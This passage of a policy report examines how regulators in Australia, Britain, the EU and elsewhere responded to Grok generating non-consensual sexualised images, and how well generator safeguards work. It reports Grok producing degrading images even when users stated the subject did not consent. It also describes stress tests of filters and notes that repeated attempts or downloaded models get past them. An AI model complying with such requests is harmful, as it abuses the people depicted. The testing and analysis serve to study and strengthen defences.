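The Australian government published a draft of a new online safety law in September 2026. The Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's November report on the resulting bill, *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), examined whether the new duty was clear enough, how the bill defined harm, what it would cost companies, and a proposed power to issue removal notices for fake nude material. The government, which lacked a Senate majority, made a deal with the Greens four days after the committee tabled its report. The Senate passed the bill by 36 votes to 23 on 25 November, and the House of Representatives approved the final version the same day by 97 to 43, according to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk* (2026).

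Online services will have to "take appropriate action to ensure a safe online environment" (quoted in Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions*, 2026) and assess their risks every year. The main duty starts in about a year and will replace the existing codes and standards, according to Stan's *Australia passes online safety law letting users sue big tech* (2026). It will also replace the Basic Online Safety Expectations, according to the law firm Mallesons' *Digital duty of care* (2026), written when the draft came out.

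The new duty should make the dispute over categories much less important because it covers social networks, apps, games and AI chatbots. An image generator should therefore fall within it whether it counts as part of X or as a separate service. The duty also requires protection from "seriously harmful material and conduct", which is broader than the CSAM and other unlawful material covered by the existing rules. Intimate image abuse of adults would presumably qualify, which would let eSafety examine how a generator produces such images instead of removing them one by one.

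The penalties are also larger, with fines of A$109 million or up to 5% of global revenue for a company that breaches the duty. Under the deal with the Greens, individuals and groups will be able to sue, and a separate body will handle complaints outside court. Tina Popa, a law lecturer at RMIT University, pointed out that the original plan had no dedicated right to compensation for people who had already suffered harm (So (2026), in *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation*). The new right to sue probably comes too late for people whose photos Grok altered in January 2026, because the duty did not exist then.

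eSafety can already issue removal and blocking notices against apps and websites "predominantly designed or used" to generate fake nude images, according to Telecompaper's *Australia introduces faster online abuse takedowns and higher penalties*. Because the notices target the product itself, a nudification site can no longer satisfy eSafety just by checking its users' ages.

It probably doesn't cover Grok, because xAI did not design Grok mainly to make fake nudes and people use it for many other things. A lawyer for eSafety might point to the words "or used" and to CCDH's estimate of how many of Grok's images were sexualised, but that estimate left out Grok's other uses. For a general tool, eSafety will have to rely on the broader duty.

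The breadth of that duty is also the main objection to it. Google, Meta, TikTok and Snap warned that the bill would lead to censorship, but the Commissioner rejected that claim (Stan, 2026, *Australia’s online safety chief rejects censorship fears over new bill*). David Brat, the US ambassador, said that such large penalties for "vaguely defined" harms would push platforms to censor lawful speech. That objection is stronger against a general duty to keep people safe than against a narrow rule on non-consensual sexual images.

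Opposition leader Angus Taylor has promised to repeal the law if his party wins the 2028 election. By then, the main duty will have been in force for at most about a year. Judging by eSafety's cases against X, a contested case under that duty would take longer than that to finish.

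## How far a national regulator can bind a foreign company

X accepted that some Australian rules apply to it when it asked the Federal Court to place it under the social media code. A company can accept that and still deny that an Australian order controls what people see in Canada. A company with no staff or money in Australia can also ignore the order, and the regulator may be unable to collect a fine even if it has clear authority over the company. People arguing about "extraterritorial" regulation often treat these issues as one.

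### Which foreign services a law covers

Online safety laws usually apply based on where a service's users are, regardless of where the company is based. The Digital Services Act covers services offered to people in the EU. Britain's Online Safety Act covers foreign services that have a significant number of British users or target the British market, and it can cover smaller services that pose a serious risk to people in Britain. Australia's eSafety Commissioner can order the removal of illegal material that people in Australia can access.

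Ofcom applied the British test to the American message board 4chan, which says it has no operations outside the United States. But 4chan told advertisers that it had more than 20 million monthly visitors and that over 7% of its users were British, according to court extracts in Reason's *4chan & Kiwi Farms Can't Sue U.K. Internet Regulator in American Court* (2026). That is about 1.4 million British users, the largest group after Americans. Ofcom relied on these figures when it decided that the Act covered the site.

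This approach stops companies from choosing their regulator by choosing where to incorporate. It is harder on small websites, which can't know the law of every country where somebody might visit them. That objection barely applies to X, which sells advertising and subscriptions across Europe and runs its service there through an Irish company.

### The stabbing video

On 15 April 2024 an attacker stabbed a bishop during a livestreamed service at a Sydney church, and footage spread on X. eSafety ordered X to remove 65 posts. X blocked them in Australia, but eSafety objected that Australians could still see them with a VPN, which makes a user appear to be in another country. Under Australia's Online Safety Act, material counts as removed only if nobody in Australia can access it, so eSafety argued that X had to hide the posts from everyone worldwide.

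The Federal Court temporarily ordered X to hide the posts worldwide on 22 April. On 13 May Justice Geoffrey Kennett declined to continue the order. The Act required X to take "all reasonable steps" to remove the posts, and he concluded that these did not include hiding them worldwide. If they did, he reasoned, an Australian official could decide what people in every other country saw on an American company's service. Kennett relied on comity, the principle that states respect each other's authority over their own affairs, and thought other countries would probably ignore or disparage such an order.

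The ruling has limits as a precedent. Kennett decided only whether to extend a temporary order, and eSafety dropped the case in June 2024 before a full hearing. He was also interpreting one statute, so Parliament could try to require worldwide removal in clearer terms.

Courts elsewhere have been more willing to consider worldwide orders. In 2017 the Supreme Court of Canada upheld an order requiring Google to remove a company's websites from its search results everywhere. Two years later the EU Court of Justice held that EU law did not prevent a national court from ordering Facebook to remove a defamatory post worldwide. But a federal court in California blocked enforcement of the Canadian order in the United States. A worldwide order may therefore have little force in a company's home country, although the company may still obey it to protect its business in the country that issued it.

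### What geo-blocking leaves visible

eSafety has since accepted geo-blocking in some cases. In September 2025 it sent X removal notices for short videos that Australia's classification board had banned, along with close copies of them. eSafety gave X 24 hours to act and said it would treat geo-blocking in Australia as "substantive compliance". If X did nothing, it risked a penalty of up to A$825,000 a day. The concession applied only to those notices, so it does not prove a general policy.

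Suppose the woman in the holiday photo lives in Melbourne and eSafety orders X to remove the picture Grok made of her. X geo-blocks it in Australia, so her colleagues no longer see it in their feeds. But a cousin in New Zealand, a recruiter in London and anyone in Melbourne with a VPN can still open it. Somebody abroad can save the picture and upload it again, and X may not recognise the copy.

The case for a worldwide order is stronger for fake sexual pictures of private people than it was for the stabbing video. Footage of an attack on a bishop is news, and countries can reasonably disagree about whether people should see it. It is much harder to argue that people in any country have a legitimate interest in seeing the fake pictures. Many countries, including the United States, prohibit them, so removing one everywhere would cause less conflict between legal systems.

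American law may help the Melbourne woman more than Australian law does. The Take It Down Act's wording does not limit removal requests to Americans. If the picture is explicit enough to qualify, she can report it herself, and X then has 48 hours to remove it. A bikini picture would probably not qualify.

X's own geo-block of January 2026, which applies only where such images are illegal, has a different weakness, because it depends on where the person using Grok is. A stranger in a country with no relevant law could still use the Grok tool inside X to make a picture of the Melbourne woman, then post it where her followers would see it. (X's separate ban on such edits by the Grok account applied everywhere.)

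X also decides for itself what is illegal in each country, and its January statement named no countries. Britain's offence of creating an intimate image was not yet in force, so on a literal reading of the statement, X could have let British users generate such pictures privately until February.

The Amsterdam court drew the line differently, by prohibiting xAI from undressing people who live in the Netherlands.

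| Whose location matters | Example | What the rule still allows |
|---|---|---|
| The viewer's | eSafety's notices to X in September 2025 | People abroad can see the material |
| The Grok user's | X's geo-block of January 2026 | Users elsewhere can make a picture of anyone and post it |
| The home of the person shown | The Amsterdam order against xAI | Grok can undress people who live elsewhere |

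The Dutch approach protects victims best. It also intrudes less on other countries than hiding a news video from their citizens, because the court is protecting its own residents. If Offlimits is right that the order applies worldwide in practice, it protects people who live elsewhere too.

### Collecting a fine from abroad

Ofcom has collected very little of what it has imposed in fines under the Online Safety Act. In a letter to a House of Lords committee on 6 October, Ofcom's group director for online safety said it had issued 31 fines to 11 providers, worth more than £7 million in total (Griffiths, 2026). Only two providers had paid, and their combined £135,000 was less than 2% of the total.

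If a company has assets in Britain, collecting the debt is fairly simple. Ofcom obtains a court judgment, and bailiffs can then seize property. If the assets are abroad, Ofcom first has to find them, often with help from foreign police or private investigators. Griffiths wrote that some providers had deliberately incorporated in places where company registers disclose little. Even when Ofcom finds the assets, a foreign court may refuse to recognise the British judgment.

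Ofcom first asked 4chan for its assessment of the risk of illegal content. On 27 August 2025, 4chan and the company that runs Kiwi Farms, another American forum, sued Ofcom in Washington. They asked the court to declare, in effect, that Ofcom could not enforce the Act against them, according to Covington's *4chan and kiwi farms ask federal us court to declare unenforceability* (2025). Ofcom fined 4chan £20,000 that October for not supplying information, and a further £520,000 in March 2026, mostly for failing to use age checks on pornography.

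Judge Rudolph Contreras dismissed 4chan and Kiwi Farms' lawsuit against Ofcom, the UK regulator, on 15 September 2026 (Curcio, 2026, *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act*). US law generally protects foreign governments and their agencies from being sued. It makes an exception for commercial activity, but Contreras found that Ofcom had been acting as a regulator. He wrote that the forums were trying to use American courts "as a sword against Ofcom rather than as a shield".

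US law may still protect the forums from Ofcom's fines. Contreras did not decide whether Ofcom had violated the forums' rights, or whether it could collect its fines in the United States. But he noted that American courts generally refuse to enforce foreign judgments that violate the US Constitution, and that they need not enforce foreign penalties at all. Byrne (2026), who is 4chan's lawyer, quotes both remarks approvingly in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case*. He answered Ofcom's renewed demand for the £520,000 with an AI-generated picture of a hamster, according to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… spin your wheels*.

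Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told MPs on 20 October that if foreign courts stood in the way, there would come a point when "we have to accept that we won't be able to recover that money". Byrne describes this as an admission of defeat. That is probably fair for 4chan's fines, but by Byrne's own count Ofcom has sent orders to around 200 American platforms and only four have refused. (Some of the others may have done no more than reply.)

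A provider can also change its service without paying. Ofcom (2026) reported in September that a pornography provider had introduced age checks as Ofcom fined it £730,000. Of the nine providers that had not paid by October, four had geo-blocked Britain and three had changed nothing, according to an account of Dawes's evidence quoted in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026). So Ofcom sometimes gets the result it wanted when a fine is unpaid, but a provider indifferent to Britain can carry on as before.

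Unlike 4chan, X earns money in Britain and contests Ofcom's demands in British courts instead of ignoring them. X, Meta and TikTok recently lost a challenge to Ofcom's requests for data on content moderation (Law360, *Meta, X, TikTok Lose Fight Over Ofcom Data Demands*). Griffiths expects large companies to be more likely to pay fines, and to have British assets that Ofcom can pursue if they don't. If Ofcom fined X over Grok, X would probably contest the fine, and defending it would be a bigger problem for Ofcom than collecting the money.

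### Blocking the service

When fines fail, Ofcom can ask a court for "business disruption measures". The court can order payment and advertising companies to stop dealing with a service, or internet providers and app stores to cut off access to it. But Ofcom has to show that the service is still breaking the law. If a provider geo-blocks Britain and leaves its fine unpaid, Ofcom cannot get such an order against it, even though the provider could reopen to British users at any time.

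Griffiths suggested several changes to the committee:

- A court could act against a service that has stopped breaking the law but could easily start again.
- Failure to pay a fine would be sufficient grounds for an order.
- For an urgent temporary order, Ofcom would need only grounds to suspect a breach and a risk of serious harm, not proof that a breach was likely.
- An order could extend to copies of a blocked site without a new hearing.
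- In urgent cases, Ofcom itself could require a provider to take temporary action.

Byrne calls temporary blocking "more or less unilateral" censorship, which is an exaggeration for the first four proposals because they leave the decision with a court. The description fits the last proposal better, which is presumably why Griffiths wrote that such a power would need limits and safeguards. But the last proposal also best suits an episode as short as Grok's, because a regulator with this power could have told X to switch off photo editing in the first few days while it gathered evidence.

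Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok on 10 and 11 January 2026, respectively, but left X itself available. Malaysia restored access on 23 January, after its regulator said that X had added safety measures. Indonesia did the same on 1 February, after X sent a letter describing the steps it was taking. Indonesia said it could block Grok again if X broke its promises.

The blocks secured specific commitments to two governments and cut off easy access to the standalone service in the meantime. It is harder to tell how much the blocks changed Grok, because other governments were pressing X at the same time. Reuters' tests in February showed that the commitments did not guarantee safety.

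Blocking works less well against an embedded generator than against a standalone one. An internet provider can block Grok's own website by its address, but it normally cannot separate Grok's replies from everything else on X because the connection is encrypted. A government that wants to stop the embedded tool therefore needs X's cooperation or has to block the whole platform. Blocking all of X would cut off much lawful speech, and anyone with a VPN could still get through.

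Brazil has shown that X will give way to a block in a large market. Its Supreme Court blocked the platform at the end of August 2024, after X refused to suspend certain accounts and appoint a legal representative in the country. The court also took money from the Brazilian accounts of X and Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet business. X complied with the orders, paid its fines and returned after more than five weeks. X and Starlink were separate companies under Elon Musk's control at the time, and many lawyers criticised the court for making Starlink pay X's fines. SpaceX now owns both, so a regulator might more easily justify pursuing the group's assets, though that would depend on national law.

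### Prosecutors and app stores

French prosecutors can pursue individuals as well as companies. They expanded an existing investigation into X's algorithms and alleged data offences to cover Grok's sexual deepfakes and suspected complicity in distributing CSAM. Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026) reported that French police and Europol, the EU's police agency, searched X's Paris office on 3 February 2026. Prosecutors summoned Musk for questioning on 20 April, but he did not appear.

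Investigating judges took over the case in May despite Musk's absence, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). Prosecutors asked them to place Musk, the former X chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three of the companies under formal investigation, a step that can lead to a trial. If those summoned do not appear, the judges can issue a warrant with the same legal effect. Musk called the inquiry "politically motivated" in July 2025, before prosecutors added Grok to it.

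By late August 2026, the judges had apparently not taken that step. *Elon Musk* (Noude, 2026) reported that Johanna Brousse, head of the Paris prosecutors' cybercrime section, was still calling for it in a forthcoming book. *La justice française repart à l'offensive contre Elon Musk et X* (Godard, 2026) cited unconfirmed reports that magistrates might treat X as a co-author of its users' offences, which could in theory lead to a block.

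So far the investigation has allowed police to search for evidence that a foreign regulator might struggle to obtain through written requests. It has not led to a trial or a public finding about Grok. Its main threat is a prison sentence for the chief executive, because the company could pay a fine for him. That threat depends on whether he travels to France, which Musk can avoid. French police arrested Pavel Durov, the head of the messaging service Telegram, when he landed near Paris in August 2024, and Telegram soon agreed to give authorities more data about suspected criminals.

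Apple and Google could have acted against X without any of these legal difficulties. On 9 January 2026, a group of US senators wrote to both companies, asking them to remove X and Grok from their app stores until X fixed its policy violations. The senators cited the stores' own rules. Under Google's rules, apps that allow the exploitation of children are subject to "immediate removal", and Apple's rules bar material that is "just plain creepy". Two days later, a member of the public quoted the letter to eSafety and asked it to consider writing to the two companies as well, but eSafety's reply did not mention them.

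The senators had no power to order the removal they had asked for and, unlike eSafety in the OmeTV case, they had no formal finding to show the stores. Both apps were still available in late January. The letter may still have had some effect, since a store can press a developer in private or hold back an update. Even if the stores had removed X and Grok, people could still have used both on the web.

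### The objections of X and the US government

X has also complained about foreign regulators in disputes that don't involve Grok. In July 2026 it objected to Australia's enforcement of its ban on social media accounts for under-16s, according to iTnews' *Musk's X says Australia social media ban crackdown undermines international law*. In the earlier stabbing-video case, Musk asked what would stop any country from controlling the entire internet if one country could censor content for all the others.

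A precedent that let eSafety hide a video worldwide would be just as useful to a government that wanted to hide criticism of itself. This is a strong argument against worldwide orders, but a much weaker one against national rules for what X offers to people in that country. States ordinarily regulate foreign businesses that sell to their residents, and X can switch Grok off in a country whose rules it finds unacceptable.

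4chan also argued that Ofcom had not properly served its notices. This objection deserves attention because the notices carried a threat of prosecution and the company was in another country. But it concerns how a regulator delivers its demands, and a regulator could meet it by using official channels between governments, though this would be slower.

On 24 September 2026, the US government applied to support X and Musk at the EU's General Court, where they are trying to overturn the €120 million fine over blue checkmarks, advertising and data access, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026). Assistant Attorney General Shumate accused the Commission of pursuing "American companies not present or operating within its jurisdiction", as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *US clashes with EU over $136 million fine*.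 A Commission spokesperson replied that the EU had a "sovereign right" to make laws protecting its citizens, as reported in Cook and Chan's *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (2026).

Shumate's description hardly fits X's Irish company, which is one of the applicants and runs the platform in Europe. It better fits X's American parent and Musk, who has brought a separate case. The court may have to decide how far responsibility extends up a corporate group, which would also matter for Grok because xAI and SpaceX are American companies. No ruling has been reported.

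Two bills in Congress, the GRANITE Act and the HOMEFRONT Act, would remove foreign regulators' immunity when Americans sue them over such orders. Either would reverse the result in the 4chan case, so Ofcom could be sued in the United States for trying to fine an American website. That might discourage regulators from pursuing small American sites, from which they are unlikely to collect a fine anyway. It could also affect cases against X if regulators feared that an American court would award damages against them.

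American critics complain that British and EU regulators overreach, while the Online Safety Act's supporters call its enforcement a paper tiger (Smith, 2026, *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?*). Both complaints can be partly right, because the Act covers many foreign companies that Ofcom cannot force to pay fines. Neither the Commission nor Ofcom is publicly known to have closed a Grok case because of US pressure, though outsiders cannot tell whether the pressure has slowed them. Even Byrne, who wants Congress to pass the GRANITE Act, accepts that Britain has a sovereign right to block 4chan within its borders.

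## How well safeguards in the generator work

A safeguard inside a generator takes effect wherever the developer switches it on, without anyone having to collect a fine first. A developer can filter the training images, check the user's written request (the prompt) and any photo the user supplies, check the finished picture, and limit who can use the tool and where. Each of these measures can miss abusive pictures and block harmless ones. Journalists and researchers have measured Grok's failures to block abusive pictures several times, but nobody appears to have published a figure for the harmless pictures it blocks.

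### Filtering the training images

An image model's output depends on its training data, so a developer can try to prevent abuse by leaving out the images that make it possible. Removing CSAM is the minimum, but it isn't enough, because a model can combine things it learned separately. A model trained on both ordinary pictures of children and adult pornography may be able to produce sexual images of children even if its training data contained none. Thorn and All Tech Is Human, two American nonprofits, therefore recommend removing images of children from training sets that include adult sexual content. OpenAI, Meta and Google are among the companies that have pledged to follow their recommendations.

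In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025), Creţu, Kireev and colleagues tested whether removing images of children from training data keeps a model from generating such material. They first compared more than 20 automated ways of finding children in collections of captioned images. The best method found 94% of them. Commercial models often learn from billions of images, so missing 6% would leave millions of pictures of children in the training data.

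Researchers trained models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered versions of two public image collections. They could not lawfully or ethically try to make CSAM, so they tested the models on pictures of a child wearing glasses instead, which also require a model to combine two things. Human raters judged the results. With the filtered models, a user needed at most 12 prompts to have a high probability of getting the picture. The children in those pictures looked at least six years older than the ones from unfiltered models. This gives the youngest children some protection, but the law also covers older children.

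The filter also made the models worse at drawing playgrounds, and worse at producing young women when the prompt asked for a "woman" or a "mother". A more drastic filter can work better, but it limits the model much more. Creţu and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which developers removed all people from the training images and then could not get the model to draw any people, and few customers would want such a model. The makers of Stable Diffusion 2 used a milder filter, which removed images that software had rated as strongly sexual, but later researchers still got explicit pictures from the model.

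These experiments used models that generate images from text alone. Grok's editing tool is given a photo of the person, so removing children from its training data would presumably protect a child in an uploaded photo even less. Filtering nudity out of the training data would also do little for the woman in the holiday photo if the stranger wants her in a bikini, because any ordinary collection of pictures includes swimwear.

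### Checking the prompt

A prompt check screens the request before the model runs. It takes little computing power, and it should stop a user who openly asks for something abusive.

Nine Reuters reporters in the United States and Britain submitted fully clothed photos of themselves and one another to the Grok chatbot and asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. They told it that the photos showed friends, colleagues or strangers who had not agreed, which should have made the requests easy to refuse. Between 14 and 16 January 2026, Grok produced sexualised images in 45 of 55 attempts. In 31 of those cases the reporters had warned it that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had said that they would use the picture to degrade the person.

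An image generator normally cannot tell whether the person pictured consents, but in this case the user told it. One reporter told Grok that a colleague was shy, had been a victim of child abuse and "DEFINITELY doesn't consent", and Grok made the pictures anyway. A weak filter might miss a hint, but it is hard to see how any working rule about consent could miss such an explicit statement. The result is consistent with Jess Asato's untested allegation that xAI gave Grok permissive instructions.

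*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) studied public conversations in which Grok had produced a non-consensual sexualised image of a real person. About 42% of the requests asked Grok to remove clothing or increase nudity, 60% asked for a more revealing picture, and 54% asked for a sexualised outfit (one request could fall into several groups). A check that looked only for nudity would therefore have missed many of them. Some requests also make sense only in light of earlier messages, so the paper recommends checking the whole conversation.

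Stricter checks are likely to refuse more harmless requests. *OVERT* (May 2025) introduced a test set for image generators, with 4,600 harmless prompts that might look risky and 1,785 unsafe ones for comparison. It tested five leading models on both sets and found that wrongful refusal was widespread. The harmless prompts were designed to provoke refusals, so the finding does not show how often an ordinary user would meet one. Developers have also released several generations of models since the study.

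### Checking the photo

The developer can run more checks when a user supplies a photo. Software can look for a real person's face, estimate the person's age, or compare the face with one the user has verified. On X, it can also determine whether the photo came from someone else's post, which would have been a useful warning sign in January.

A safeguard that recognises famous people would help only some victims. Fontana and colleagues classed about 24% of the people targeted as celebrities, 25% as content creators and almost 23% as private individuals, who would not be on a list of well-known faces. About 81% of those targeted appeared to be women or girls.

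The simplest rule applies regardless of the subject's identity or consent, as X's rule of 14 January for the Grok account does. Such a rule also stops a woman from making a bikini picture of herself. How often that happens is unknown, because the published tests of Grok used requests that it ought to refuse. Measuring it would require submitting a few hundred edit requests with the subjects' consent and counting the refusals.

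Grok sometimes responded to the Reuters prompts with a picture of a different, apparently invented, person. Reuters did not count this as a success for the user. Replacing the person protects whoever was in the original photo, and a developer could in principle do it deliberately, although there is no sign that xAI did.

People can also try to protect their photos before posting them. Several research groups have developed alterations, usually too small to notice, that are meant to spoil AI edits of a photo. *BODYBENCH* (2026) tested recent versions of this defence against nudification, which earlier evaluations had not done. Protection fell towards that of an unaltered photo as the attack differed more from what the defender had assumed. It concludes that good results on ordinary editing tasks cannot support claims of protection against nudification. For now, the method is not a reliable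 defence, and it would do nothing for photos already posted.

### Checking the finished picture

A check on the finished picture can catch sexual details that nobody requested, which a prompt check cannot. But it cannot distinguish an abusive edit from an ordinary beach photo from the picture alone, since both may show a woman in a bikini. To tell them apart, the software has to compare the result with the original photo and the request.

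Fontana and colleagues used a comparison of this kind to find abuse, and their results give a rough idea of how well it would work as a filter. They used Qwen3.5, an open AI model, to examine the user's request, the original photo and Grok's picture in 50,041 conversations. Qwen3.5 flagged 2,643 of these as cases where the user had asked for a non-consensual sexual image and Grok had complied. After human annotators checked the model's work, the estimate fell to about 1,500.

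That implies that at least four in ten of the model's alarms were false. But the false alarms came to only about 1,100 conversations, so a company using the same check would wrongly block roughly one harmless picture in 40. Many of those would presumably be borderline. That error rate seems acceptable for a tool that posts straight into a public feed. It would be harder to accept in a professional editing program, where the filter might block a fashion photographer's work every day.

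Age is harder to judge. The best child detector in Creţu and colleagues' tests missed 6% of children and needed a lot of computing power, and a filter on finished pictures would have to run similar software while the user waits. A developer can reduce the misses by treating anyone who might be under 18 as a child, but the filter would then refuse more pictures of young adults.

Nobody outside xAI has published a test of the output screening that the company now says it uses.

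### Limits by account, payment and country

Some limits do not check what the user requests. When X restricted the Grok account's image tool to subscribers, it blocked everyone who would not pay, including harmless users, but still allowed abusers to use the tool for $8 a month. Lefkowitz (2026) audited 43 incidents and argued that the paywall made money from the feature without dealing with the underlying risk, according to a summary by Fontana and colleagues.

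Account limits are more useful against people who keep trying. If each attempt has a probability *r* of getting past the checks, the probability that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ, the formula that Creţu and colleagues use to measure how hard a model is to misuse. Suppose a filter stops 95% of attempts. A user who tries 14 times has about a 51% chance of getting the picture. If the developer suspends the account after three refusals, the chance falls to about 14%. Improving the filter to 97% but still allowing 14 tries would reduce it only to about 35%. The calculation treats the attempts as independent, which real ones are not, but it explains why a good filter can still fail against a determined user. Suspension depends on recognising the same person in a new account.

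On 14 October 2026, Ofcom disclosed new restrictions on Grok, as The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reported. Punto Informatico's *Contenuti illegali su X* reports that xAI now blocks people with British internet addresses from viewing, generating or sharing pornographic content in the Grok app. The change is notable because it affects the standalone app, which is mostly outside Ofcom's powers. xAI may have wanted to avoid the age checks that British law requires for pornography.

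Much of what users requested in January might still be available despite the block, because a picture of a colleague in a bikini is degrading but would not usually count as pornography. Punto Informatico also points out that the block is easy to get round. Nobody has published a test of how often it works.

### Grok before and after the restrictions

X's January restrictions are the closest thing to an experiment on these safeguards, but the evidence is messy because X changed several things within a week and different people measured different products before and after. In the table, "share" means the proportion of Grok's pictures in some rows and the proportion of abusive requests that succeeded in others.

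| Test | Dates in 2025 and 2026 | What it examined | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | 20,000 pictures from Grok on X | 53% showed people in minimal clothing |
| AI Forensics | 13 and 14 January | Pictures from Grok on X | Under 10% showed people in minimal clothing |
| Reuters, first round | 14 to 16 January | 55 abusive requests to the Grok chatbot | 82% produced a sexualised image |
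| Reuters, second round | 27 and 28 January | 43 abusive requests to the Grok chatbot | 67% produced a sexualised image |
| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February to 27 March | 50,041 public conversations in which Grok made an image | About 3% produced a non-consensual sexualised image |

The public account clearly improved, but by how much is uncertain. The 53% includes every picture of a person in a bikini or underwear, whether or not the person had agreed, while the 3% includes only sexualised pictures of real people that Fontana and colleagues judged non-consensual. The figures therefore don't show that abuse fell from 53% to 3%.

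The 3% figure does not measure how often Grok refused abusive requests, because Fontana and colleagues examined only conversations in which Grok had produced an image. The figure could be the same whether Grok refused nine abusive requests for each one it granted or refused none. Their sample also left out 1,436 conversations whose images they could not retrieve, perhaps because X or a user had deleted them. Even if all of those conversations had been abusive, the share would have stayed below 6%.

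Although the share was low, the sample alone contained about 1,500 such conversations in 37 days, and the abuse continued throughout. If the subscriber limit was working, paying customers made nearly all of these requests. During the same weeks, the companies' lawyers denied in the Amsterdam case that Grok still permitted non-consensual intimate images. Some of the 1,500 would fall outside a legal definition of an intimate image, but probably not all of them.

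Reuters tested the chatbot that users talk to directly, and its safeguards improved slightly at best. The success rate for abusive requests fell from 82% to 67% in two weeks. With so few attempts, this drop could easily be chance, and the reporters did not use exactly the same 55 prompts both times. xAI did not tell them whether it had changed anything between the two rounds. Only seven of Grok's responses across both rounds described a request as inappropriate. Other failed attempts produced an error, no answer or a picture of somebody else, so some of the failures may have had nothing to do with safety.

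X fixed the generator's public output much more thoroughly than the output that only the user saw. Public output was the right place to start, but it was also the part that journalists and regulators could count.

It is less clear which measure worked. A paywall on its own should reduce the number of pictures without necessarily changing what they show. But the share of people shown in minimal clothing also fell before 14 January, so either abusive users left at a higher rate than others or xAI had already tightened its filters without announcing it, and both are plausible. Pressure for changes also came from outside government. The Next Web reported that Apple had privately threatened to remove Grok from its App Store over the images.

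Ofcom may have better evidence than any of these outsiders. It planned an audit of Grok on X for February and March, roughly the weeks that Fontana and colleagues studied, but it has not published the results. Its October statement led some newspapers to repeat the finding that Grok ignored warnings about consent. Readers could think Ofcom had just discovered this, but the finding comes from Reuters's tests in January.

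### The same requests to other companies' chatbots

Reuters also put identical or nearly identical prompts to OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama. All three declined every time and usually added a warning about consent. This is strong evidence that xAI could have blocked these requests with existing technology. Vergnolle goes further and argues that xAI deliberately removed Grok's guardrails or chose not to build them in its pursuit of speed, edginess and market value.

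The comparison shows less about how safe the other three are, because the reporters told the chatbots that the subjects had not consented, and ChatGPT gave that as its reason for refusing. An abuser would more likely say nothing about consent, or claim to be the person in the photo. The Times reported that ChatGPT, too, had let users "digitally undress" women, according to a legal summary of the Ofcom investigation. Both reports can be accurate, since a chatbot may refuse a request that mentions the lack of consent and accept one that doesn't.

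A generator can also achieve a perfect refusal record by refusing too much. Reuters did not ask the rivals for any legitimate edits, so its test cannot distinguish a well-judged filter from one that rejects every picture of a person in swimwear. A fairer comparison would give each generator the same mixture of abusive and harmless requests, and include some in which the user lies. According to Ofcom's *Transparency notice* (2023), last updated in August 2026, the regulator planned to test a range of companies' AI models that summer, but for content harmful to children who use them, which is a different question. It has not published those results either.

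### What testers cannot lawfully try

The published evidence on safeguards is weakest for CSAM, the most serious abuse, because testing them directly is usually a crime. A researcher who asks a generator for a sexual image of a child has made illegal material if the safeguard fails. Good intentions are not a general defence, and in many countries keeping the image as evidence would be a further offence.

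Researchers get around the problem in two imperfect ways. They can test a stand-in, like the child wearing glasses, but the result may not carry over, because a developer will usually have safeguards against sexual images of children that the stand-in never triggers. Or they can examine pictures that other people have already made in public, as the analysts did in January. This reveals failures but not how many attempts a safeguard stopped.

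Developers can have the same difficulty. xAI and X cited it in Amsterdam as their reason for not testing prompts that state a child's age. A company in that position is claiming that its safeguard works in an area nobody has tested.

In November 2025, the British government proposed letting ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection bodies, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test, without committing an offence, whether a model can produce CSAM. The proposal was an amendment to the bill that later became the Crime and Policing Act. The government said the tests could also cover extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images. No authorised tester appears to have published a result for Grok. The scheme would be most useful if testers published failure rates, which need not reveal anything that would help an abuser.

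Tests involving adults are simpler because volunteers can consent, as the Reuters reporters did with one another. But Reuters did not ask for full nudity or explicit sexual acts, and Grok produced neither. The 82% and 67% figures therefore do not show whether Grok would have blocked the most clearly illegal pictures.

### Models that users can download

Most of these safeguards run on the developer's computers. If a company releases a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, anyone can run the model on their own machine and leave out the checks on prompts, photos and results. The company also can't suspend these users, because they don't have accounts.

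The choice of training images is the only safeguard that stays with a model when someone downloads it, but further training can undo it. Creţu and colleagues found that further training on pictures of children removed nearly all the protection from their filter, and that this could succeed even if the filter had been perfect. They conclude that current methods of filtering out children offer limited protection for models that stay on a company's servers and none for models that users can download.

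Abusers already use such models. According to *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of nudification on the message board 4chan, public collections of models and commercial websites have made the barrier to producing these images "remarkably low". People with modest technical skill can adapt a model to depict a particular person. New laws may not easily stop them. Fontana and colleagues cite a study of three forums where people make such images, in which Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026) found that a new American regulation had not suppressed the activity.

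Safeguards in Grok would certainly send some abusers elsewhere, and no study has measured how many. But finding another model and getting it to run takes far more effort than a single public request to Grok. The accounts in Bouchaud's sample had made just over two pictures each on average, which looks more like people joining a trend than people who would set up their own software to continue it. A refusal from Grok would probably stop users like that, but it does little to deter a person who has already decided to target someone and is willing to spend an evening on it.

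## How well detection and removal by the platform work

If Grok refuses to make a picture, the user can make it with other software and upload it to X. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) counted almost 35,000 downloadable models made to depict particular people, with just under 15 million downloads in total. Of the more than 2,000 models it examined in detail, 96% targeted women. Grok's safeguards have no effect on pictures made with these models, and a platform can catch such pictures only during or after upload.

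A platform can act on users' reports, match uploads against known images, run classifiers (software that sorts new images), limit how far a suspect post spreads, and ban accounts.

### Reports from users

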